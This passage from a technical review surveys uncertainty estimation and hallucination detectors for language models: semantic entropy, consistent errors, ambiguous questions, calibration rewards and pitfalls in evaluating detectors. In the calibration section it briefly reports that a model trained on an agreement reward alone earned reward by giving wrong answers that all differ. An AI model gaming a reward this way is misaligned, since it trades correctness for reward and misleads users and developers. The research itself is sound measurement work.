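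$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model is asked the length of an object in a picture, and six of ten reasoning traces end with "3 inches" and four with "2 inches." At the end of each trace, the model gives that trace's answer a probability of 0.99. Reading the answer's probability after a single trace therefore gives 0.99, while sampling whole traces shows that the model reaches "3 inches" only about 60% of the time. Resampling only the final answer after one trace has the same problem, because it would nearly always give the same answer.

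In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. The table shows how well two scores ranked the answers of Qwen3-VL 8B, where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order. The last column is for a version of the model trained to reason.

| Questions | Score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
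| Mathematics with images | Probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics with images | Agreement of ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| General knowledge | Probability of the answer | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| General knowledge | Agreement of ten samples | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Pet breeds | Probability of the answer | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Pet breeds | Agreement of ten samples | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

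To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took general-knowledge questions where the trace mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the same answer's probability. The probability's ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that the probability mostly reflected what the trace had already stated. Longer traces weren't the cause, since they went with lower confidence.

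Agreement among whole traces was the better score in all six comparisons with reasoning, but it isn't always reliable. On pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, agreement ranked answers much worse with reasoning than without it. A model can misread the same feature of an image in every trace, and more reasoning won't reveal that mistake.

Sampling ten long traces takes a lot of compute. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested whether fewer are enough, using three open models with up to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number, which requires access only to text. Their combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. The table shows AUROC.

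| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

A score combining agreement and stated confidence did better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone gives a very coarse score. Stated confidence can rank the many questions on which both samples agree, which probably explains the improvement. These figures measure ranking only, so a user would still have to calibrate the combined score on labeled answers. The models were also much weaker than the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

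Sampling from partway through a trace is another way to save computation. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) draws ten continuations of up to 200 tokens to estimate confidence in individual steps. But traces have no clear boundaries between steps, and a resampled trace may contain entirely different steps, so it's often unclear what to compare.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence more accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that it could raise small models' confidence without a matching rise in accuracy on problems designed to mislead them, though the paper warns against generalizing this result to larger models.

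### Restoring calibration

Developers can try to restore calibration through training. Yu and colleagues add a second reward to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. It pays correct answers for agreeing with other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing. With *Q* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *a* for the share of the other samples that agree with it, the total reward is

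$$R = Q + \lambda\left[Q\,a + (1-Q)(1-a)\right]$$

Suppose four of eight samples give the correct answer, "Paris", while three say "London" and one says "Rome". With λ = 1, each "Paris" gets a reward of 1 + 3/7, or 1.43, because it agrees with three of the other seven samples. Each "London" agrees with two of the others and gets 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, while "Rome" agrees with none and gets 1. Training therefore discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer, which makes that answer look confident.

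After training on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, the models had these average results on four sets of factual questions, three of them new to the training:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Training with the second reward alone reduced Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA to about 3%, because a model can earn this reward by giving wrong answers that all differ. In the combined reward, λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Once it exceeds 1, among answers that no other sample shares, wrong ones earn more than correct ones. This may be one reason why Llama reached only 27% accuracy on HotpotQA with the combined reward, compared with 31% when trained on correctness alone. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* likewise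 found that earlier training methods improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a reasoning model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would answer the question correctly, and it is trained to match its success rate over a group of attempts. After reasoning, it estimates whether its particular answer is correct. The first estimate is close to the one Nakkiran and colleagues' theory requires, which models that reason at length usually lack. The method improved calibration on mathematics and question answering without a large loss of accuracy.

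Other methods leave the model unchanged. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, without labeled answers. Lamb (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, reports that adjusting a single temperature can improve semantic calibration.

When Yu and colleagues fitted a classifier to the word overlap among sampled answers, the untrained Llama model had an average ECE of 0.029, slightly better than the 0.031 of the model trained with their reward. The trained model still had the higher AUROC, 0.79 compared with 0.75. A user with labeled questions may therefore not need to retrain a model to calibrate it, though retraining can make the model's samples more useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

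## Consistent errors and ambiguous questions

Semantic entropy helps find errors only if wrong answers tend to vary and right answers tend to agree. Either part of that assumption can fail:

| Question | Four samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney, Sydney, Sydney, Sydney | 0 | All wrong |
| What is one essential component of the fire triangle? | Fuel, heat, fuel, oxygen | 1.04 | All right |

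In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) use the first question to criticize such scores. Australia's capital is Canberra, but the model makes the consistent error of answering "Sydney", so every answer falls into one cluster. The second question is ambiguous, meaning it has several acceptable answers. A fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, so each sample is right, yet the samples form three clusters. A detector that flagged every entropy above 0.5 would accept "Sydney" and flag the correct answers about fire.

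### How often models repeat a mistake

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each trivia or science question, they compared the model's most likely answer with 15 samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as a consistent error only if an entailment model classified all 16 answers as equivalent. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as small models, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The low temperature probably inflates the count, because some of these answers would vary at temperature 1.

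The researchers then ran two tests of error detectors on four models. The wrong answers were all consistent errors in one test and all varied in the other. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
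| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy could not detect the consistent errors, because their entropy is by definition zero or close to it. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain than the errors. The other detectors also got worse, but P(True) and the classifiers stayed well above chance. The models therefore contain some information about these errors that repeated sampling doesn't reveal.

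Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, found a similar problem in newer commercial models. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), normally with ten samples per question, on seven benchmarks:

- questions about finance and law
- AmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible readings
- HotpotQA
- SQuAD
- amounts on images of handwritten cheques
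- summaries of invented financial texts
- multi-part questions about long regulatory and financial documents

The share of hallucinated answers for which all samples fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero in all these cases. Its AUROC on GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the seven benchmarks, compared with an average of 0.79 in the 2024 experiments on older models.

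But a single cluster doesn't always mean that the model repeated the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by embedding similarity, with cutoffs between 0.80 and 0.95, instead of testing entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings, so they can end up in the same cluster even though they contradict each other. A graded score based on the same similarities supports this explanation. Like Kernel Language Entropy, it takes the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues. On GPT-5.4, it had an AUROC of 0.75 on the summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for standard semantic entropy. The samples must have differed in some way for the graded score to work, so some of these errors were probably confabulations that the clustering hid. The graded score didn't help everywhere, and on GPT-4.1 mini's summaries it did slightly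 worse than guessing.

### Adding token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that a small set of samples misses. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3, four samples will all be "Sydney" about 24% of the time. The estimated semantic entropy is then zero, but the probability of 0.7 still shows some uncertainty. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.99, neither measure helps detect the error.

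Pawar and colleagues tested several ways to use both signals. Their TopK score needs no labeled answers to train on. For *N* responses, it is

$$U_{\text{TopK}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \text{Var}(\bar{\ell}_1, \dots, \bar{\ell}_N)$$

*H*<sub>i</sub> is the average token entropy of response *i*, computed over the candidates that the interface returns. The second term is the variance of the responses' average log-probabilities. The interface returns only one candidate per token for GPT-5.4, so every *H*<sub>i</sub> is zero and only the variance remains. For ten identical responses, the variance would be about zero too.

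CoCoA, an existing method, multiplies the surprisal of the main answer by its average dissimilarity to the samples. With *u* for the surprisal, either summed or averaged over tokens, and *s* for similarity,

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = u(y^*) \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - s(y^*, y_i)\right]$$

Graded similarity lets the method detect small differences between answers in the same cluster. But if every sample is identical to the main answer, the product is zero regardless of the token probabilities.

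The remaining two methods train a classifier on labeled answers. The gated method uses a semantic score when there are several clusters and a classifier on token features when there is only one. The stacked method gives a classifier both semantic and token features for every question. The table shows AUROC on GPT-5.4 for one version of each method.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
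|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Long documents | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Cheques | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Some version of the stacked method was best or tied for best in 11 of the 26 usable combinations of model and benchmark, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each benchmark had at most 200 labeled examples, and the long documents had only 30. On every benchmark, the best method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method.

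The token signal helped most where one detail decides whether an answer is right. In one finance question, the correct date was December 15, 2022, and the model got only the year wrong, giving 2021. Keeping three candidates per token instead of one raised TopK's AUROC on these questions from 0.62 to 0.72. On SQuAD, response length was the strongest feature. Correct SQuAD answers are short extracts from a passage, so this result may reflect the task's format and may not carry over to other questions.

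Both signals still missed many errors. Among the hallucinated answers with a single cluster, between 21% and 56% had a lower TopK score, which indicates more certainty, than the median answer without a hallucination. With an uninformative score, 50% would fall below that median. The 56% must come from SQuAD, the only benchmark where hallucinated answers had the lower median. The score was informative on the other six benchmarks, but at least a fifth of these errors still fell below the median for answers without a hallucination.

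*Semantic Energy* uses the logits instead of the probabilities. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. In the toy model from the first section, raising the three logits from 1.61, 1.39 and 0 to 11.61, 11.39 and 10 leaves every probability unchanged. Earlier research found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data, so their level might show how familiar a question is. For a cluster *C* among *n* samples, with *z*<sub>t</sub> for the logit of the token at position *t* and *T*<sub>s</sub> for the number of tokens in answer *s*, the score is

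$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} z_t$$

Suppose the samples for each of two questions form a single cluster, and the average logit is 25 for the first question and 18 for the second. The semantic entropy is zero for both, but the scores are −25 and −18, so the second answer counts as less certain. The table covers only questions whose samples formed a single cluster. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so its AUROC is always 0.50.

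| Model and questions | Share of answers that were wrong | AUROC of the logit score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese factual questions | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese factual questions | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 |

These are modest improvements over guessing. The paper compares the score with semantic entropy but not with ordinary token probabilities, which might have worked as well. It also acknowledges that training doesn't directly fix the scale of the logits, which behave like a measure of confidence only because of how developers initialize and regularize networks. The method needs the logits, so it rarely works with commercial models.

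### Consulting a second model

Different models often make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model, trained a classifier on that model's activations and combined its score with that of the original classifier. The last row of their results above shows this combined method. On science questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered, a second model with only 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.85, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88.

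*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the meanings of answers from several models. In the 5% of cases where one model's own samples disagreed least, the models disagreed with each other significantly more when the answer was wrong. Some earlier methods use a second model only when the first seems uncertain, so they would skip these cases. A second model is less useful for catching popular misconceptions, which both models may have learned from the same kind of text.

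### When an ideal model would also vary

Questions like the one about the fire triangle have aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the model had learned every relevant fact. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and better training could reduce it.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both in terms of an ideal distribution over meanings, *p*\*, and the model's own distribution, *p*:

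$$-\sum_i p^*_i \log p_i = -\sum_i p^*_i \log p^*_i + \sum_i p^*_i \log \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy of the ideal distribution. The second is the epistemic part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal distribution and the model's. It is zero if the two match.

When a question has only one right answer, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is the surprisal of that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy is then a reasonable guide to epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model divides its probability between two answers and the entropy is at least 0.50, neither answer can have a probability above 0.8. The right answer therefore has a surprisal of at least 0.22, so high entropy guarantees some epistemic uncertainty.

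Low entropy guarantees only that an answer is probably right, and that guarantee depends on how well the model does on average. Suppose a model's surprisal for the right answer averages 0.3 nats over 100 questions, for a total of 30. On 80 of them, it gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9. Each time that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, which adds at least 2.30 to the total. At most 13 of the 80 confident answers can therefore be wrong, so at least 67 (about 84%) are right. On harder questions, the average surprisal can be high enough that the guarantee disappears, and the model could then make many consistent errors.

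Neither guarantee holds when a question has several acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0 if both are right and equally common, but 0.69 if only one is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this distribution can distinguish them, even with better clustering or more samples.

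To test this, the researchers needed questions with known ideal distributions. They took 468 questions from MAQA, whose questions have several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They estimated how common each answer is by counting how often it appears in Wikipedia with the question's key terms, using an entailment model to check the matches. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The table shows how well three scores ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, averaged over base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. A score of 0.5 means random order.

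| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Neural network on the model's activations | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Disagreement among models also failed on ambiguous questions, where three models could each be sure of a different right answer. A second model might still expose a consistent error such as "Sydney".

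The experiment shows a real limit, but it defines epistemic uncertainty as divergence from the answer frequencies in Wikipedia, while most users care about whether answers are correct. A model that answered "oxygen" 98% of the time and "heat" or "fuel" 1% each would always be right, yet its epistemic uncertainty would be 2.18. This may also explain why some scores were negatively correlated with epistemic uncertainty on the most ambiguous questions. When the ideal distribution is spread out, a model that settles on one good answer has low entropy but a large divergence. The results therefore don't show how well semantic entropy detects false answers to ambiguous questions.

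### Missing knowledge, free choice and unclear questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, judged answers by whether they were acceptable, which is closer to most users' concerns. They also separated two situations that people often call ambiguity. A question can be clear but allow several answers, or it can be missing information that the answer depends on. The researchers used GPT-5 and human checkers to turn MAQA questions into 539 sets of three:

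| Source of uncertainty | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in the Jammu region, did India add to its list of recognized languages in 2003? | Look it up or decline to answer |
| Free choice of output | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Give any valid answer |
| Ambiguous input | Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India? | Ask which region |

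The examples in the table come from the paper's explanations and instructions, with the first slightly reworded, and aren't a single set of three.

Three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered 65–69% of the first kind correctly and 71–77% of the second. On the third kind, they nearly always chose an interpretation and answered with apparent confidence instead of asking for clarification. Semantic entropy can then be close to zero even though the question has no definite answer. Free choice among good answers raises semantic entropy instead. With *N* equally good answers, each has probability 1/*N* and surprisal log *N*, which is 1.10 for three answers and 3.00 for 20.

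Goloburda and colleagues compared the methods by discarding the answers each method rated most uncertain and measuring how much accuracy improved. When missing knowledge was the only problem, methods that combine token probabilities with agreement among samples worked best. When the model was also free to choose among answers, token-based scores could do better than agreement alone or the combined methods, because disagreement among samples no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

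The researchers also mixed unclear questions with clear ones and counted an answer to an unclear question as wrong unless the model asked for clarification or declined. Since the models rarely did either, a score had to distinguish the unclear questions from the clear ones. Asking the model to state its confidence worked well on these questions, especially with the largest model. When the researchers mixed all three kinds of question, agreement among samples was often the best score. So a user who doesn't know what kinds of questions to expect can't choose a method from its results on trivia alone.

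Rewriting an unclear question can help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In a method that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the target model answers each one repeatedly. With *Y* for the answer, *x* for the question, *C* for the clarification and *I* for mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the clarification,

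$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_C\left[H(Y \mid x, C)\right] + I(Y; C \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once the question is clarified, and the method treats it as epistemic. The second is the aleatoric part. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" If the question is about a team, the model always answers "the New York Yankees", and if it is about a player, it always answers "Yogi Berra". With equal numbers of each answer, the total entropy is 0.69. None remains after clarification, so all of it is aleatoric. If the model's answers about the player had varied, some of the entropy would have been epistemic.

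Walha and colleagues replace the clusters with graded similarities between embeddings. The table shows AUROC for telling ambiguous questions or instructions from clear ones.

| Method | Questions, Phi-4 | Questions, Llama 4 | Instructions, Phi-4 | Instructions, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarification with clusters | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
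| Clarification with graded similarities | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Clarification clearly helps to find unclear inputs, though it helped much less on real questions than on synthetic instructions. It can require up to ten clarifications with ten answers each, and GPT-4o wrote the clarifications in these tests. Walha and colleagues used the total uncertainty to predict wrong answers, so their results don't show whether the epistemic part alone would detect errors better. Pawar and colleagues tested a version of the epistemic part on GPT-5.4, and it did about as well as standard semantic entropy. Clarification also can't help when a clear question allows several correct answers, such as "Name one component of the fire triangle".

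Papers also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. *Semantic Energy* and the work on cross-model disagreement describe variation among one model's answers as aleatoric. Under the clarification method, variation in the answers to a clear question is epistemic. The label therefore doesn't reliably show what a score measures, so users need to check which samples the score compares.

### Can these scores detect truth at all?

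Chen and colleagues argue that the main uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, and graph-based methods estimate the number of groups from a matrix of similarities. They argue that P(True) sorts answers into regions of high and low confidence inside the model. Clustering can show that points lie close together, but not that the group corresponds to anything real. Chen and colleagues exempt token entropy, groups of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correct and incorrect answers from this criticism.

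The central point is sound for scores based on agreement. Four samples of "Sydney" have an entropy of zero, and so do four samples of "Canberra", so semantic entropy can't distinguish the two cases. One could object that uncertainty scores are supposed to measure a model's beliefs, so if training has taught the model something false, an accurate score should show high confidence and the fault lies with the model. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring beliefs is useful for research, but they answer that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge these scores by whether they predict correctness.

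The argument is weaker for P(True). The evidence is a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) fall in different regions of the model's activation space. The model computes P(True) from its activations, so some separation is expected whether or not the score tracks truth. P(True) also had an AUROC of 0.66 on Tan and colleagues' consistent errors, where agreement among samples gave no useful information.

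Chen and colleagues also listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each method. For semantic entropy and P(True), the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists. They cite this low overlap as a sign of unreliability, but it also suggests that the methods measure different things.

A score can predict errors even if it can't verify an answer. Agreement among a model's answers is evidence of truth when the model usually gives right answers more consistently than wrong ones, and Tomov and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate average results, and that the most dangerous errors are those a model makes consistently and confidently.

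In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect confabulations, so a consistent error like "Sydney" falls outside their claim. Tan and colleagues' results support this narrower claim, since semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied. Farquhar and colleagues also thought that confabulations make up a large share of errors. This may be less true of newer models, because the number of consistent errors stays steady in larger models, but Pawar and colleagues' clustering makes the current share hard to estimate.

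Ambiguous questions remain a problem even when the claim is limited to confabulations. Semantic entropy measures only whether the answer varies, so it can be high both when a model gives arbitrary answers about a drug's target and when it names different correct components of the fire triangle, which has three. A user has to know whether the question has one right answer before treating high entropy as a warning.

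## Testing a detector before relying on it

Users can't tell from a score's formula how often consistent errors or ambiguous questions will make it misleading on a new task, so they have to test it on labeled answers. The same procedure works for any of the scores described so far. Users collect cases like those the detector will face, label them, compare the detector with baselines that need little computation, and set a threshold. They repeat the test when the model changes. A mistake at any of these steps can make a poor detector look good.

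### Choosing the test cases

The best test cases are the model's own answers to questions from its actual users. Many public datasets use answers written in advance, which can contain clues that real answers lack.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a measure of word similarity between answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any information from the model. DRIFT, the paper's own classifier, which uses the model's activations, reached 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. This drop is better evidence that the original test was flawed than the 0.98 score is, because the word-similarity measure uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in real use.

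Answers that a model wrote freely can also contain such clues. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as a dataset of freely written answers, DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.91, but word similarity alone reached 0.77. On RAGTruth, most of the detectors performed close to chance, and DRIFT's AUROC was 0.47.

### Labels that depend on wording or length

Someone then has to decide which answers are right. Many studies automate this with ROUGE-L, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer. An answer commonly counts as right if it scores at least 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 and counts as wrong. If the reference is that full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of France is London" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

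*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the labeling method affects the ranking of detectors. The table shows each detector's AUROC on Mistral 7B's answers to real Google searches, first with ROUGE labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. EigenScore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal activations are.

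| Detector | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. Human raters also checked 200 of the answers and agreed with 40% of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE and 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers.

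Random labeling errors would not have changed the order. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive what happens if labeling errors are unrelated to the detector's score. With *p* for the share of "right" labels that are correct, *q* for the share of "wrong" labels that are correct and *A* for the true AUROC, their result simplifies to

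$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (p + q - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the detectors' ranking stays the same as long as *p* + *q* is above 1.

The ranking can change if the same property affects both the score and the labeling errors, as answer length often does. A longer answer usually has a lower probability and a lower ROUGE score, so a long but correct answer can get both a high uncertainty score and a "wrong" label, which the test counts as a successful detection. *The Illusion of Progress* showed this by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. With ROUGE labels, the measured AUROC on the Google searches rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, though the repetition added no information.

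Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labeling answers, using eight uncertainty methods, four models and four sets of questions. Answer length looked like a competitive detector when labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when language models judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed most closely with human raters in a check of 450 answers, each rated by four people.

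A language-model judge still needs to be checked on the task it will be used for. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels for claims in biographies with human labels. The labels matched on 98% of English claims but only 89% of Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. The judge should also be a different model from the one that computes the uncertainty score, because a shared misconception would make the judge mislabel the same outputs that the detector gets wrong.

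### Beating a cheap baseline

A detector that samples ten answers should do better than one that needs almost no computation. Useful baselines are the length of the answer, its probability and a simple classifier that uses only the text. Shapiro and colleagues ran the length check on HALT.

Length can be a strong baseline even with good labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral answered three sets of questions after seeing five worked examples, and GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for perplexity and 0.73 for semantic entropy. This differs from Santilli and colleagues' result, perhaps because they asked for a single sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. If length predicts errors when the labels are accurate, it is real evidence of error, and a method that needs more computation has to add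 to that evidence.

The probability of the whole answer is another baseline that studies often omit. Vashurin and colleagues compared it with sampling methods on question answering, translation and summarization. The table shows how well each method ranked answers of different lengths, where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order.

| Method | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
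| Probability of the answer | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Average entailment between samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Sampling took more compute and was less accurate for very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but it was clearly worth the extra compute for longer answers.

### From a ranking to a threshold

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector flags 40% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). It flags 40 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so fewer than half of the 85 flagged answers are wrong. The 915 accepted answers still include 60 errors, so their error rate is 6.6%, down from 10% without the detector.

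The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are:

| Errors per 1,000 answers | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | about 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 500 | 200 | 25 | 89% |

The detector's AUROC would be the same in all three rows. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of errors at the threshold that matters. Suppose detector A gives 40% of errors a higher score than any right answer and ranks everything else at random. Detector B gives 40% of right answers a lower score than any error and ranks everything else at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.70, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, A catches 43% of errors and B catches 8%.

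A user should decide what false-alarm rate is acceptable and report the share of errors the detector catches at that rate. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports such figures for Mistral 7B on TriviaQA. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, token entropy caught 22% of errors, semantic entropy 45% and the paper's own method 69%. Their AUROCs were 0.65, 0.73 and 0.88, so the method with an AUROC of 0.88 still missed almost a third of the errors at that false-alarm rate. Most studies don't report such figures, and recent benchmarks such as *OpenHalDet* (2026), which covers 16 detectors, still use AUROC as their main measure.

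A detector's default threshold can be far from the right one. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, one detector had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of generated images at the usual threshold of 0.5. It gave nearly all images, real or generated, a score below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught more.

The area under the precision–recall curve, another common summary, changes with the model's error rate. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), one detector scored 0.73 on this measure when tested on a medical model's answers, although its AUROC of 0.37 was worse than guessing. About 77% of the answers were hallucinated, so a random detector would have scored about 0.77.

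A rejection–accuracy curve shows the whole range of choices. To draw one, the user discards the most uncertain answers a few at a time and plots the accuracy of those that remain. In the example with 100 errors, discarding the 85 flagged answers raises accuracy from 90% to 93.4%. Discarding 85 answers at random would leave it at about 90%, and a perfect detector would raise it to 98.4%. At this point, the detector has achieved 41% of the possible improvement. The prediction–rejection ratio, which Vashurin and colleagues used in their comparison, applies the same idea to the areas under the curves:

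$$PRR = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{detector}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

The curve is often more useful than this single number, because a team that can review only 5% of answers doesn't benefit from a good ranking of the other 95%.

### Conformal thresholds

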